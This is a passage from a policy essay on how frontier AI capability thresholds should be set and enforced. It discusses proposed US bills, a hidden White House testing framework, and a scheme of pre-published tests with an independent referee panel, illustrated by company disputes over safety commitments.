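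The three main bills in Congress differ over how much authority the government should have. Hashim and colleagues explain that all of them would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require official approval before each release. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act prescribes the least of the three. A regulator that approves releases one at a time would have a threshold even if it never wrote one down, because companies could infer roughly where it lay from each refusal.

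Putting the government in charge of the measure doesn't guarantee that it will be public. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing leading models in August 2026 but kept it from the public, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Secrecy may be justified for some tests, since a detailed list of what a dangerous model can do would also interest attackers. But outside researchers can't check a hidden threshold or point out that it is set at the wrong level.

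All of these plans face a problem that the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) identified in OpenAI's proposal for federal rules. The proposal's most important parts, including evaluations of severe risks, comparable reports and outside audits, rely on methods that nobody has developed yet. Putting a different body in charge wouldn't supply those methods, although a regulator with a budget and legal powers could get them developed sooner.

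### Shared words, published tests and a referee

A compromise would keep the loose threshold descriptions that companies and governments already share, but add strict rules for applying them. Each company would publish its tests and cut-offs before it had a model's results. It would also agree in advance on who settles a dispute over the wording and what happens until it is settled.

Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) take a similar approach in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, which considers when an AI incident is serious enough for one country to involve others. They propose criteria that every country could use to decide whether to escalate, while each remained free to respond under its own laws. Matthew Ball also worked on the harmonisation proposal. The main difference is that harmonisation sets the level at which a company must act, while common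 escalation criteria set the point at which countries should start talking to each other.

A referee could have helped in OpenAI's dispute with the Midas Project in February 2026. The two sides disagreed about whether one safeguard applied only to autonomous models, and no independent body could settle this before the release. With an agreed procedure, OpenAI might have had to follow the stricter reading until a panel had heard both sides, perhaps within 30 days. The panel wouldn't have needed a numerical threshold, since the dispute was about what a sentence meant.

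Publishing the cut-offs in advance would have helped in other cases. When Anthropic tightened its cut-off for critical failures between one Claude model and the next, outsiders learned of the change along with the new model's result. If Anthropic had announced and explained the new figure beforehand, outsiders would not have had to wonder whether the result had influenced the choice.

This arrangement has drawbacks. A panel takes time, and a company that must wait for one while its rivals release their models will resent the delay. Some cut-offs in biology are too sensitive to publish, so the company would have to lodge them with a trusted outsider. Companies would also want a say in who sat on the panel. Finally, the panel can only interpret the threshold as written. If a company writes a weak threshold and applies it faithfully, the panel will have to find in its favour. A common minimum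 is meant to prevent this.

The two approaches can therefore work together, and the balance depends on the field. In cybersecurity, the tests are good enough for a common minimum now, as long as someone keeps replacing them. For automated research, the calculation is easy, but a threshold of a fivefold increase is too high to give early warning. In biology, a common number would be mostly guesswork until experts produce the missing estimates. Until then, published tests and a referee are probably the most that companies and governments could honestly agree on.
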